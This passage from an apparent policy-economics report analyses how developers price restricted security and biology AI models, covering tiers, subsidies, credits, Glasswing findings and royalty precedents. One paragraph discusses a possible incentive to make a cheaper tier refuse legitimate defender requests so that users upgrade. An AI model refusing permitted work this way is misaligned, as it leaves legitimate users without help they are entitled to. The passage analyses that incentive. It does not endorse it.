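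Some security researchers complain that Blue's limits leave them worse equipped than attackers, who can download open-weight models and remove the safeguards. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* repeats this complaint from TechCrunch. A lower price would not resolve it, because their objection is to the limits.

### What the developers charge

The table compares each restricted model with a general model from the same developer and about the same time. Prices are in dollars per million tokens read and written, and come mainly from the developers' own price lists, including Anthropic's *Pricing* and *Claude Fable 5.2* and OpenAI's *Flagship models* and *GPT-5.6 Cyber*. The last column gives the cost of the scan from the first section, which reads 40 million tokens and writes 2 million.

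| Date in 2026 | Restricted model | Price | General model | Price | Cost of the scan (restricted / general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview | $25 / $125 | Opus 4.6 | $5 / $25 | $1,250 / $250 |
| June | Mythos 5 | $10 / $50 | Fable 5 | $10 / $50 | $500 / $500 |
| August | GPT-5.6-Cyber | $12.50 / $75 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $4 / $20 | $650 / $200 |
| September | Mythos 5.1 | $10 / $50 | Fable 5.1 | $10 / $50 | $500 / $500 |
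| November | Mythos 5.2 | $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $400 / $400 |
| November | GPT-6 Cyber | $20 / $100 | GPT-6 Astra | $10 / $50 | $1,000 / $500 |

The June row is the most informative because Mythos 5 is Fable 5 with fewer safeguards. The two models have the same price, so Anthropic charged nothing extra for removing safeguards. It has priced the later pairs the same way. In April, Mythos Preview cost five times as much as Opus 4.6, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic charged more for a dangerous model, because Mythos Preview was also much more capable and had no public version to compare it with.

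The June price cut mattered a great deal to small defenders. The water utility's task cost $1,250 with Mythos Preview and $500, the utility's entire budget, with Mythos 5. Anthropic now charges $400 for it.

OpenAI doesn't charge extra for relaxed safeguards either, at least in Blue. Its price list for large customers shows Blue users of GPT-5.6 Sol paying the model's ordinary rate. OpenAI does charge more for the specially trained models in Red. GPT-5.6-Cyber costs about three times as much as Sol for input and almost four times as much for output. But Sol's price was promotional, so these multiples probably overstate the usual gap. GPT-6 Cyber costs twice as much as GPT-6 Astra and two and a half times as much as the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, which costs $8 for input and $40 for output.

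The extra training could explain the surcharge. Extra computing is less likely to explain it for GPT-5.6-Cyber, because OpenAI built that model on Sol and each token probably costs about the same to serve as Sol's. OpenAI may also charge more because Red customers are willing to pay more. Outsiders can't tell how much training, monitoring and profit each contribute, because OpenAI's price lists don't break down the surcharge.

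A restricted specialist model doesn't always cost more. GPT-6 Rosalind, OpenAI's model for approved life scientists, has the same API price as GPT-6 Astra, but on the price list for large customers, GPT-6 Rosalind Research costs 50% more, at $15 and $75. The older GPT-5.5 Rosalind came in Research and Discovery versions, and OpenAI charged $5 and $25 for each.

Google has published no price for its Fairwind Program, which gives governments, infrastructure operators and other partners access to a restricted security model. Partners must use phishing-resistant login and keep track of which employees use the model. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* directs applicants to their Google Cloud account team. Flynn (2026), in *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises*, reports more than 650 partners and describes the model, Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, as much cheaper to operate than the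 largest general models. In July, TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* (2026) found no published price or selection criteria for the model's predecessor. Without a published price, Google can negotiate a different one with each partner, and a small hospital cannot tell whether a bank got a better deal.

### Why the price per token can mislead

Models differ in how many tokens they use for the same work. Anthropic warns that Opus 4.7 and later models may divide the same text into up to 35% more tokens than earlier models do. Opus 5.5 costs 20% less per token than Opus 4.6, but if it used 35% more tokens, reading the same code would cost 8% more. OpenAI notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to use more tokens than Sol because it reasons at greater length, so the difference in what they cost to use may be larger than the difference in their list prices.

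An approved defender can also choose a cheaper model within the same tier, and for many defenders, approval to use one with fewer blocks is worth more than access to the most expensive model. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 67.6% on CyScenarioBench and Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7%. A Red Team customer could therefore have used Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and paid $200 for the scan instead of $500, without getting a lower-scoring model. Mythos 5.2 has since scored 76.3%, which may justify its $400 cost.

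### Versions and discounts

In economics, price discrimination means charging customers different prices for something that costs the same to supply. The seller can offer several versions and let customers choose, or set the price according to who the customer is.

Anthropic's prices vary with speed. Batch processing of Mythos 5.1 costs half the usual price, so a defender who can wait pays $250 for the scan. Fast mode for Mythos 5.2 costs twice the usual price, or $800. These differences partly reflect cost, but they also lead customers to sort themselves by urgency. Red customers cannot get a batch discount on GPT-5.6-Cyber because the model does not support batch processing, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak Red*.

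OpenAI also varies its price by type of user, giving every verified government body access to Blue at half the commercial price. This would lower the $200 scan with Sol to $100. The discount is easy to administer because OpenAI has already checked who the customer is. But it isn't based on ability to pay, so a wealthy federal agency pays the same reduced rate as a town council, while a charity that runs a clinic pays full price unless it gets free credits.

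Large customers can often negotiate lower prices. Anthropic considers volume discounts case by case and says discounts may be available for academics. A volunteer has little bargaining power and will usually pay the list price. Some of the poorest users may therefore pay the highest price.

### The Ramsey rule

In 1927 the British mathematician Frank Ramsey worked out how a government could raise a given sum from taxes on many goods while doing the least harm to buyers. Economists later used the same reasoning for companies that must cover a fixed cost:

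(p − c)/p = k/e

Here p is the price and c is the marginal cost, so the left side is the share of the price that is markup. The number e measures how strongly buyers respond to price. If e is 2, a 1% price rise reduces their purchases by about 2%. The number k rises from zero towards one as the company needs to raise more money. Solving for the price gives:

p = c / (1 − k/e)

Suppose a million tokens cost $4 to serve and k is 0.8. For buyers with e = 2, the markup is 40% of the price, so they pay $6.67. For buyers with e = 4, it is 20%, so they pay $5. The less responsive group pays more because a higher price reduces its use by less.

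Suppose each group would buy 100 million tokens at $4 per million, and each group's e is the same at every price. At the Ramsey prices, the first group buys 36 million tokens and pays $96 above marginal cost. The second buys about 41 million and pays $41 above marginal cost, which brings the total to $137. A single price could raise at most about $131 above marginal cost. If the fixed cost were $137, a developer limited to one price would make a loss and might not offer the model.

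A profit-maximizing company follows the same formula with k equal to one, and in this example would charge $8 and $5.33. The less responsive group pays more in either case, so an outsider who sees only the two prices cannot tell whether a developer is only covering its costs or maximizing its profit.

### Urgent need and tight budgets

The buyers who most need protection may respond least to price. A hospital under attack will pay almost anything for help that day, while a bank with a large security team can wait or try a rival's model. If e is 2 for the hospital and 4 for the bank, the hospital pays $6.67 and the bank $5. Under the rule, this is efficient because the hospital will buy most of what it needs anyway. But the rule assumes that a dollar matters equally whether a hospital or a bank pays it, and many people would reasonably reject that assumption.

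Defenders with small budgets can get the highest price or the lowest, depending on how they react to price rises. Suppose the water utility spends exactly $500 a year on tokens, whatever they cost. A 1% price rise then reduces its purchases by about 1%, so e is 1 and the price under the rule is $20 per million. The utility gets 25 million tokens for its $500, instead of the 125 million it would get at $4. A volunteer who stops buying as soon as the price rises would get a low price.

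The rule also leaves out people who benefit when someone else repairs a flaw. Let b be the benefit to outsiders from each million tokens that a group uses. The formula then becomes:

p = (c − (1 − k)b) / (1 − k/e)

If the hospital's use benefits outsiders by $5 per million tokens, its price falls from $6.67 to $5. If the benefit is $10, the price falls to $3.33, which is below marginal cost. Only a fifth of the benefit counts, because k is 0.8 and the developer has to recover any discount from its other customers. If a government paid the fixed cost, k would be zero and the whole benefit would count.

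A developer that has vetted its customers can instead give hospitals a discount because of the work they do. This would mean charging them less than the profit-maximising price, so the discount would depend on the developer's goodwill or on outside pressure.

### When price tiers widen access

Price tiers widen access when they bring in users whom a single price would have shut out. Suppose a scan costs $100 to run, ten banks value it at $1,000 each and 20 charities value it at $300 each. A profit-seeking developer with one price would charge $1,000 and make a $9,000 profit from the banks, because charging everyone $300 would bring in a profit of only $6,000. If it could charge the banks $1,000 and the charities $300, its profit would rise to $13,000 and the charities would get scans too.

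With 50 charities instead of 20, the best single price becomes $300, which earns the developer a $12,000 profit and already serves everyone. Charging banks and charities different prices raises the banks' price to $1,000 and the developer's profit to $19,000, but nobody new gets a scan. The extra $7,000 comes entirely from the banks. A test of any commercial tier is therefore whether it increases the total number of users. A developer could show this by publishing how many customers of each type it serves before and after the change.

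OpenAI's government discount probably gives access to some town councils that couldn't afford the full price. For a large agency that would have paid in full, the discount only reduces OpenAI's revenue. The surcharge on Red could widen access if OpenAI used the money to charge other defenders less, but a price list doesn't show how the money is used. While the servers are full, a discount may not raise total use.

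Charging more for a more permissive version also gives a developer an incentive to make the cheaper version refuse too much. In 1849 the French engineer Jules Dupuit explained that railways left roofs off third-class carriages, though roofs would have cost little, so that passengers who could afford second class would pay for it. Safeguards could have the same effect, since each legitimate request that Blue refuses gives a defender a reason to apply for Red and pay several times as much per token. Anthropic charges the same price at all its access levels, so it has no such incentive to move users between them.

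The evidence doesn't show that OpenAI makes Blue stricter in order to sell Red. OpenAI says it is working on relaxing Astra's safeguards for Blue users, which would weaken the reason to upgrade. Still, charging the same for every permission level removes the temptation to restrict the lower tier to sell the higher one, and Anthropic's pricing shows that a large developer can do this.

### Resale and products built on restricted models

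Price tiers last only if customers in the cheap tier cannot resell what they buy. A town council that pays $100 for a scan with Blue could run a scan for a bank that would otherwise pay $200. If the bank paid the council $150, each would be $50 better off at OpenAI's expense. OpenAI's ban on resale prevents this, and Google has a similar ban. The bans also keep unvetted people from using the models, so they would make sense even if every customer paid the same price.

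Some organisations have no staff able to run a security model, so the developers approve certain companies to provide services or build products for them. Anthropic allows two arrangements. In a managed service, the security firm's staff operate the model, and the client receives only finished work that those staff have reviewed. In a constrained product, clients use software built on the model but cannot direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic accepts constrained products only for work at the Defense level, so a utility that wants a penetration test has to hire a managed service. It does not yet accept products that let clients write their own requests to the model.

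OpenAI bars ordinary Daybreak customers from serving outsiders but has a separate programme for partners. Companies such as Cloudflare and Cisco can build OpenAI's security abilities into their own products, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that partners have since announced more than 35 products and services.

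Partners can make access cheaper for small defenders because one approval covers many clients. If a review costs $500 and the approved partner serves 100 utilities, each utility's share is $5. The partner also employs the certified testers and maintains the secure devices, which few of its clients could afford on their own.

Selling through a partner can also add a second markup. Suppose 100 utilities value a scan at amounts spread evenly from zero to $1,000, and each scan costs the developer $200 to supply. If the developer sold directly, it would maximise its profit by charging $600, and 40 utilities would buy. If it sold through a single partner, its most profitable price to the partner would again be $600, but the partner would then charge utilities $800, and only 20 would buy. Competition among several partners selling similar scans would bring the price back towards $600. A developer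 that wants partners to widen access should therefore approve several for the same kind of work, because the 35 products do less to widen access if each does a different job.

Partners can also offer a fixed price, which small organisations may prefer to per-token billing. Forrester's *OpenAI’s Daybreak Promises To Improve AppSec But Introduces A New Pricing Model* criticises OpenAI for raising the standard for security and then charging by the token to meet it. A thorough search can be expensive. The Vanguard USA, again citing TechCrunch, puts the cost of OpenAI's search of the Linux kernel at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 issues it covered. A partner that charges a fixed fee takes on the risk of an expensive search, but it also earns more by searching less. Its clients would need to know how much of their code it had scanned, since it could report few flaws either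 because the software was sound or because it had searched too little.

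## Free and subsidised access

Volunteers with no budget can't pay either a partner's fixed fee or a price per token, so developers have provided some usage for free. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised defenders more than $1.1 billion of help, nearly all of it as access to their own models and support in using them.

### Why defenders buy too little

The software library wolfSSL handles encryption on billions of devices. Mythos Preview found a flaw in it that would have let an attacker run a convincing fake of a bank's website, and Anthropic reports that a patch now exists. The owners of those devices received an external benefit, and Pigou argued for subsidising activities that produce such benefits.

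A defender who has to pay the full cost turns down some scans that should go ahead. If a scan costs c and the resulting repairs are worth b to everyone else, the price that corrects this is:

p = c − b

Suppose scanning a small library costs $1,000. The volunteer who maintains it would pay $100, and the repairs are worth a tenth of a cent to each of ten million users, or $10,000 in total. Collecting a tenth of a cent from each user would cost more than it raised, so nobody runs the scan without a subsidy. The formula gives a price of minus $9,000. Free use would be enough to get the scan done, but if the volunteer had no time to make the repairs, paying for that time would also be worthwhile.

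A bank has its own reason to pay for scanning its payment system, because it would bear much of the loss from a break-in. If the scan is worth more to the bank than it costs, a subsidy only changes who pays. The argument for subsidies therefore applies to shared code and to public services with small budgets, but gives little support to free use by JPMorganChase on its own systems.

The benefit b also depends on someone fixing the flaws that are found. Every report takes a maintainer's time, so a subsidy that pays only for finding flaws can burden the people it is meant to help. By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they needed more time to write patches.

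### Access, credits, cash and staff

Anthropic invited open-source maintainers to apply for free use of Claude Code Security, its code-scanning tool. Users with free access have no reason to skip scans of little value. A usage credit gives them a reason, because each scan uses up part of the allowance. A discount does not help volunteers who cannot afford the rest of the price.

Recipients can spend a cash grant on whatever they lack, including an engineer's time or a rival developer's model. The Apache Software Foundation, which maintains many widely used open-source programs, is spending a donation from Anthropic on build systems, security processes and other infrastructure. Staff and training matter most to organisations that would not know how to use a credit. Under Patch the Planet, OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits supply experts who check the model's findings and help maintainers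 develop and test fixes.

The main programmes of 2026 are:

| Programme | Value and form | Recipients | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux Foundation grants, March | $12.5 million in cash from seven companies | Open-source security projects | No published end date |
| Project Glasswing credits, April | Up to $100 million in credits for Mythos Preview | Launch partners and over 40 other organisations | The preview period, then list price |
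| Project Glasswing donations, April | $4 million in cash | Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF ($2.5 million), Apache ($1.5 million) | One-off |
| Defender Advantage Fund, August | $35 million in credits | Organisations that help secure open-source software | No published end date |
| Daybreak for Frontline Defenders, September | $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support | Utilities, local governments, small banks, non-profits, open-source maintainers | Six months, as a target |
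| OpenAI's government discount, October | Half price for Daybreak Blue | American federal, state, local and tribal bodies | To the end of 2028 |

Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, two groups that fund and coordinate open-source security, also manage the $12.5 million that the Linux Foundation (2026) announced in March. Anthropic was one of the seven donors, so its $2.5 million may be part of that total.

Anthropic's Defender Advantage Fund pays for three kinds of work: patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and redesigning software to resist whole classes of attack. In August Anthropic planned to start with a few large pilot grants to learn what worked.

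OpenAI had earlier offered $10 million in credits, a hundredth of its September commitment. After attacks on American water systems, it had also offered states and utilities up to $1 million in credits, access and technical help. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) adds a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which shares warnings about attacks among American public bodies. The centre will train an initial group of local governments and water systems to use the models.

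It is unclear how much of the $1 billion is for subsidised access. OpenAI describes all of it that way in one passage, but elsewhere includes training, technical support and partnerships in the total, as does Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Subsidised access also may not be free. Qualifying for the programme does not ensure help, since OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* guarantees applicants neither funding nor access. Under OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), government bodies still pay full price for the specialised models in Daybreak Red.

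Neither company has said how much credit its recipients have used. OpenAI reported in September that 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces were using Daybreak, but did not say how many of them were subsidised. If those 2,000 shared $1 billion equally, each would have $500,000 to use in six months, enough for 2,500 scans with Sol at $200 each. A small water utility could not read the results of that many scans, let alone act on them. To use the money well, OpenAI will have to reach many more organisations or spend a large part of it on people.

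### What Glasswing found

In October, Anthropic announced that Glasswing partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. Anthropic had found another 5,500 by scanning open-source software between April and October. Partners or Anthropic rated more than 33,000 of these flaws critical or high in severity.

The partners' figure comes from only 33 reports, and organisations sorted their findings in different ways. Anthropic expects the real impact to be at least five times greater, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*. There were about 200 participants by June, so 33 reports would cover roughly a sixth, and the total would be five times greater only if the others did nearly as well on average. But most participants joined only in June, and those with impressive results may have been readier to report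 them, so the 129,000 is better evidence than the extrapolation.

There is much less evidence about repairs. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic espande l'accesso ai modelli più potenti* gives a total of just over 9,300 patches, about 7% of the flaws. More than half of the reports did not say how many flaws the organisation had patched, often because the work was unfinished, so the true share is probably higher.

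Individual partners' results are easier to interpret. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Opus 4.6. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them critical or high in severity. Companies like these have engineers who can fix their own code straight away.

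Open-source projects often can't keep up with the flaws that AI scans find. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, has tracked the public ledger of Anthropic's open-source scans. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that by November 2 Anthropic had 37,966 findings and the ledger marked 217 as fixed. In the previous eight weeks, Anthropic had added 11,813 findings and 15 fixes.

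These numbers are bad, but Glasswing produced more than the 217 repairs that *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) suggests. The ledger leaves out what partners found in their own systems. Garrity has found 442 flaws credited to Anthropic in public records, and in September Anthropic's dashboard counted 421 patches when its ledger showed 202. The 37,966 findings are what Anthropic (2026) calls candidates, meaning distinct crashes or suspected flaws counted before anyone has checked them. Still, 442 is only 8% of the 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic describes as verified.

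Garrity also argues that other people find and fix flaws while Anthropic's reports wait, citing more than 1,600 findings that Anthropic has marked as duplicates. But Anthropic defines a duplicate as a second record of a flaw that its own scans had already found. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) provides better evidence of delay, identifying 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

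Maintainers also rate the flaws as less serious than Claude does. Among flaws that both had rated, Claude rated 91.5% critical or high, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3%. The maintainer of curl, a data transfer program used in a huge number of other products, rejected 19 of 34 reports from Anthropic's newer scanning service, confirmed six as low in severity and had yet to judge nine. This is only one project, and the service sends maintainers reports that no outside firm has checked first, but it shows how free scanning can shift the work of checking to volunteers.

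Attackers have exploited only two of the 442 flaws Garrity cites. This is consistent with Garrity's view that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but also with a programme that repaired flaws before attackers found them.

### How much of this the subsidy caused

The results show what partners did with access, but most of the launch partners could have paid for it. If Apple would have run the same scans at list price, the credits saved it money but led to no additional repairs. A separate count for organisations that could not have paid would be far more informative than the total.

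Some of the flaws would also have come to light without Mythos. Anthropic acknowledges that public models can find many of them, though not the most sophisticated. Customers of its Claude Security product used one such model, Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. CyberScoop notes that Microsoft and OpenAI launched rival programmes in May, so those may have contributed to a partner's improvement over the summer. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security expert Bruce Schneier rejects the idea that Mythos finds flaws better than other models, and objects that Anthropic has withheld the details others would need to check. Mozilla's tenfold increase is evidence against his first claim, although Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

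Anthropic deserves more credit for its free scans of open-source code. Few open-source volunteers could have afforded Mythos Preview at $125 per million output tokens, even if they had been allowed to use it, and Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 projects for them. How much the scans helped depends on whether the flaws they found are fixed.

A developer could measure the effect of credits quite easily. When more small organisations qualify than it can fund, it could choose among them by lottery and compare how many serious flaws the winners and losers had repaired six months later. It could also publish how use by each group of recipients changes when the credits run out. If large companies keep using the system at list price, they probably did not need the subsidy.

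### What a credit costs the giver

A credit's face value can be far more than the developer spends on it. If recipients used the whole $100 million in credits for text written by Mythos Preview, at $125 per million tokens, they would get 800 billion tokens. If serving those tokens cost 15 cents per dollar of list price, the average for Anthropic's whole business, the credits would cost Anthropic about $15 million. The actual cost for Mythos Preview could be higher or lower.

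That estimate assumes spare processors and recipients who would otherwise have bought nothing. A recipient who would have paid full price costs the developer the entire lost sale. If u is the share of the credits that replaces such sales, and V is their face value, the cost is:

V × (u + 0.15 × (1 − u))

Giving away $100 million of credits costs a developer $15 million if none go to organisations that would have paid, $57.5 million if half do, and $100 million if all do. If the servers are full, the cost can reach $100 million even when no recipient would have paid, because the free work displaces customers who would have paid the same amount. Credits therefore cost a developer least when they go to users who could not have paid and who run their scans when the servers have spare capacity, and these users also benefit most.

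Credits can be worth less than face value to the recipient too. A maintainer with a year of unread reports may get nothing from $10,000 of extra scanning but could do a lot with the same amount in cash. Credits can still be an efficient gift. If a charity values $100 of credits at $40 and they cost the developer $15, the charity gains more than it would from $15 in cash.

A developer can also make a gift look bigger by setting a high list price. At Mythos 5.2's price of $40 per million tokens written, the same 800 billion tokens would have a face value of $32 million. Developers could avoid this problem by announcing the number of tokens as well as their value. No one can apply Anthropic's 15 cents to OpenAI's $1 billion, because OpenAI has not published its serving costs and part of the commitment pays for people.

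Skilled labour has no such gap between price and cost. If checking and repairing a flaw takes 20 hours at $100 an hour, Anthropic's 5,500 verified open-source flaws would need $11 million of labour, nearly three times its cash donations in April. Anthropic said in May that the shortage was of people to check, report and repair flaws, so further subsidies for open-source software would probably do more good if they paid for wages rather than tokens.

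### Researchers and outside evaluators

Safety researchers and outside evaluators test how dangerous a model is and whether its safeguards hold. Regulators, the public and rival developers benefit from the results without paying, so the argument for a subsidy also applies to these researchers and evaluators. Their bills can be larger than a small defender's. If Mythos 5.2 reads 10 million tokens and writes 500,000 in each simulated attack, an evaluator would pay $100 per attack at list price, or $20,000 for a study of 200 attacks.

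Independent researchers can apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, but they need a paid plan or an account with billing, so they pay ordinary prices unless they have a credit. Permission may be a bigger obstacle than price, because individuals qualify only for Defense Access, which blocks most simulated attacks. A researcher working alone would learn a good deal about the safeguards but little about what the model could do without them.

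In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues argued in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies' programmes for outside researchers were underfunded, admitted too narrow a range of people and were not independent of the companies' interests. Access has since become more formal, with published tiers and criteria, and in June Anthropic named safety testers among its priorities for expanding Glasswing. The complaint about independence still applies because developers choose who gets access and can later withdraw it.

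Free access can compromise the independence of evaluators who need the developer's goodwill for their next study. Anthropic supported the development of two similar tests, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and its Mythos Preview model then came first on both. This doesn't mean that the tests were biased. OpenAI later used ExploitBench to show that its own model, Sol, was competitive, which would have been unlikely if the test simply favoured Anthropic. But readers of a result should know who supported the evaluators.

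Charging evaluators full price would not make them independent, because the developer could still cut them off. It would also mean that only rich institutions could afford to check the developer's claims. A fee from the developer is more worrying than free access, because free tokens are useful only for the study, whereas a fee is income the evaluator may want again. The best arrangement is a fixed credit granted before the work starts, with a written right to publish and renewal decided by someone other than the developer. A public body such as Britain's AI Security Institute, which also tested Mythos Preview, doesn't depend on the developer for its salaries, though it does need the developer's permission for access.

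### Developers, governments or a levy

Developers with spare processors can provide model usage more cheaply than anyone else. At the illustrative ratio, where serving tokens costs 15% of their list price, a government that bought $100 million of tokens would pay $85 million more than they cost to serve. Developers can also act quickly, which matters when a head start lasts eleven weeks.

Developers choose who receives free or subsidised access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes how this gives them influence over which defenders have the best tools. A developer gains most from giving credits to famous companies or likely future customers, and may overlook a rural water system that is neither. It can also stop giving credits whenever money is short. OpenAI wants recipients to use its $1 billion by about March 2027, but a utility that has rebuilt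 its security work around Daybreak will still need the tool after that, and may have to pay full price.

Governments have better reason to fund hospitals, utilities and councils, since their own citizens receive most of the benefit and can vote them out if the money is wasted. Governments can also pay for staff. They are worse placed to fund shared code such as wolfSSL, because people all over the world use it and each government would prefer another to pay. To answer Coase's objection, they would have to limit the subsidy to organisations that need it.

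A levy on paying users would spread the cost of shared code more widely. One per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 would have come to about $163 million, more than all the credits it offered Glasswing. Most of the customers paying it would be doing ordinary work with public models, but nearly all of them rely on open-source software. Approved defenders should be exempt, since the levy is meant to support their work. Making every developer pay the same rate would require a law, and the levy would still miss anyone who runs a downloaded model on their own machines.

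The money could go to an independent fund, so that developers would not choose the recipients. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body might eventually be the best host for large security projects of this kind, and the Linux Foundation's pooled grants are already a small, voluntary version. The fund could let developers pay part of the levy in credits, provided it valued the credits at their audited serving cost instead of their list price. It should collect the rest in cash to pay people to make the repairs.

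## Fees for access and fees for commercial use

Some users who need cheap access today will make money from it later. A university laboratory might pay almost nothing to use a restricted biology model and then patent a resulting drug. A developer could charge such users a low access fee and a further fee only if they profit.

One formula covers the three kinds of charge:

Total payment = F + p × q + r × R

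In this formula, F is the access fee, not the developer's fixed cost. The usage fee is p × q, where p is the price per million tokens and q is the number of tokens used, in millions. The royalty is r × R, where R is the revenue the user earns from what the model helped to make and r is the developer's share of that revenue. Royalties are the most common kind of commercial-use fee.

Suppose a university group and a drug company each use 2,000 million tokens. The access fee is $10,000, the price is $10 per million tokens and the developer's share is 1%. The university group publishes its findings and earns nothing, while the company sells $50 million of a new drug.

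| | University group | Drug company |
|---|---|---|
| Access fee | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Usage fee | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Commercial-use fee | $0 | $500,000 |
| Total | $30,000 | $530,000 |

The first two charges follow Coase's scheme for fixed costs. The third is not based on the cost of service, since serving the drug company costs the same as serving the university.

A commercial-use fee can also be a fixed sum due after a particular event. Schrödinger's *End User License Agreement*, for software that simulates molecules, sets a lower price for universities and non-profit organisations. If one of them relies on data from the software in a patent application, it owes Schrödinger three times the difference between the commercial and non-commercial prices. At hypothetical prices of $50,000 and $2,000, the charge would be $144,000, whether or not the patent earned any money.

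### The case for charging on results

A royalty lets the developer keep the access fee low without guessing which users will succeed. Suppose 100 laboratories use the model and one of them develops the $50 million drug. The 1% royalty brings in $500,000. To raise the same amount in advance, the developer would have to add $5,000 to every laboratory's access fee, and a group with a budget of $32,000 could no longer afford the $35,000 total.

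A royalty also puts less risk on the user. If a start-up has a one-in-50 chance of selling $50 million of a drug, a 1% royalty would cost it $10,000 on average. An extra access fee of $10,000 would cost the same on average, but the start-up would have to pay it before knowing whether the project worked, and might run out of money before then. A developer with thousands of customers can bear that risk more easily, because royalties from a few successes make up for many failures.

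Royalties also spare people who work for the public benefit. A volunteer who repairs a free encryption library has no sales, so the royalty, r × R, is zero however many people the repair protects. For the same reason, royalties would raise very little from cyber defenders. A bank that prevents a break-in avoids a loss but has no new product to take a share of. Royalties matter more in biology, where a single discovery can be worth billions of dollars, and for companies that sell security products.

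### The gene-splicing licences

The best-known success with this kind of pricing is in biology. In 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford University and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, showed how to splice a gene into bacteria, which then copy it as they multiply. Companies later used the method to make human insulin and many other drugs.

Stanford began licensing the patents in 1981 on behalf of both universities. University researchers paid nothing, but a company paid $10,000 to sign and at least $10,000 a year, which counted towards its royalties. Early licensees paid royalties of 1% of sales on finished products, falling to 0.5% as sales grew.

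In a 2007 history of the programme, the economist Maryann Feldman and colleagues counted 468 licensees. They put the programme's income at $255 million and sales of the resulting products at about $35 billion, so licensees paid roughly 0.7% of sales. Even if every licensee had paid $10,000 to sign and $10,000 in each of 17 years, those payments would have come to only about $84 million, so most of the income must have come from royalties on successful products.

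These numbers show that an industry can grow despite a small royalty, but not that companies welcomed it. Anyone who wanted to use the method commercially in the United States needed a licence, and at these prices signing was cheaper than challenging the patents in court. The royalty ended when the patents expired in 1997, whereas fees under a contract for an AI model have no automatic end date unless the parties agree on one.

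Stanford charged no usage fee because it gave licensees only permission, and they ran their own laboratories. The developer of a hosted model also supplies the processors, so it needs to charge per token even if it takes a royalty.

### The mouse and the discoveries made with it

The OncoMouse shows how claims on results can go wrong. Harvard scientists engineered a mouse to carry a cancer-causing gene, which made it useful for studying tumours and testing treatments. Harvard licensed the patents exclusively to the chemical company DuPont, which asked researchers for a share in products they might discover using the mice. Lawyers call this a reach-through royalty, because the claim extends past the tool to whatever the user finds with it.

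*Managing Innovation* describes DuPont's licensing as increasingly aggressive and says universities protested that its terms would damage basic research and slow the search for cancer treatments. Similar complaints about other tools had led the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American medical research, to set up a working group on royalty obligations and promises of rights in future discoveries.

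NIH and DuPont reached an agreement in 1999 after four years of talks. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1999) between DuPont and NIH's parent agency, the Public Health Service, let government scientists use the patented technology in their research free of charge. DuPont promised the same terms to universities and other non-profit grant recipients. Neither government scientists nor grant recipients could use the mice to test compounds for a company's direct benefit, and a company that wanted the mice had to get a licence from DuPont and pay a fee. DuPont gave up any share of the researchers' discoveries, but it could ask the government for free samples of new mice that government scientists made.

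The economist Fiona Murray and colleagues later studied how research changed after this agreement and a similar one for another kind of engineered mouse. Citations to the original papers on these mice rose relative to citations to papers on mice that the agreements did not affect. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions new to the work, and they explored a wider range of questions. This is good evidence that DuPont's terms had been holding research back. But the agreements removed several obstacles at once, including fees and limits on sharing mice, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the royalty.

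### Where NIH drew the line

NIH (1999) tried to separate acceptable charges from harmful ones in its guidelines for universities that develop research tools with public money. If a company wants a tool for internal research, the university may charge a fee on signing or every year. It should not take a royalty on a final product that does not contain the tool, because this discourages people from using the tool. Royalties are more suitable when the company sells the tool itself or builds it into a product or service.

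This distinction explains much of the difference between the two precedents. A company that sold insulin relied on gene splicing to make every dose, but the manufacturer of a drug tested on OncoMice needs no mice to produce it.

A restricted AI model could fall on either side of the line, depending on how it is used. Chemists who get a molecule from the model can then make it without the model, as with the mouse. A security company that sends each client's code to the model for scanning is selling the model's work every time. By NIH's reasoning, the developer could charge the security company a royalty but not the chemists.

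One commenter on the draft guidelines defended reach-through royalties because they let universities obtain materials and equipment for little money upfront. NIH agreed that they did, but replied that such deals restrict later tools and multiply competing claims, so universities should agree to them only rarely. NIH based its answer on complaints and experience rather than a measurement of how much research had been lost.

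The guidelines have limits as a model for AI because they are grant conditions, not law, and do not bind private developers. NIH also noted that it had not fully explored the questions raised by software and databases. Still, its reasoning applies to a computer program as much as to a mouse, since a royalty on distant discoveries would be just as discouraging.

### Tracing, stacking and auditing

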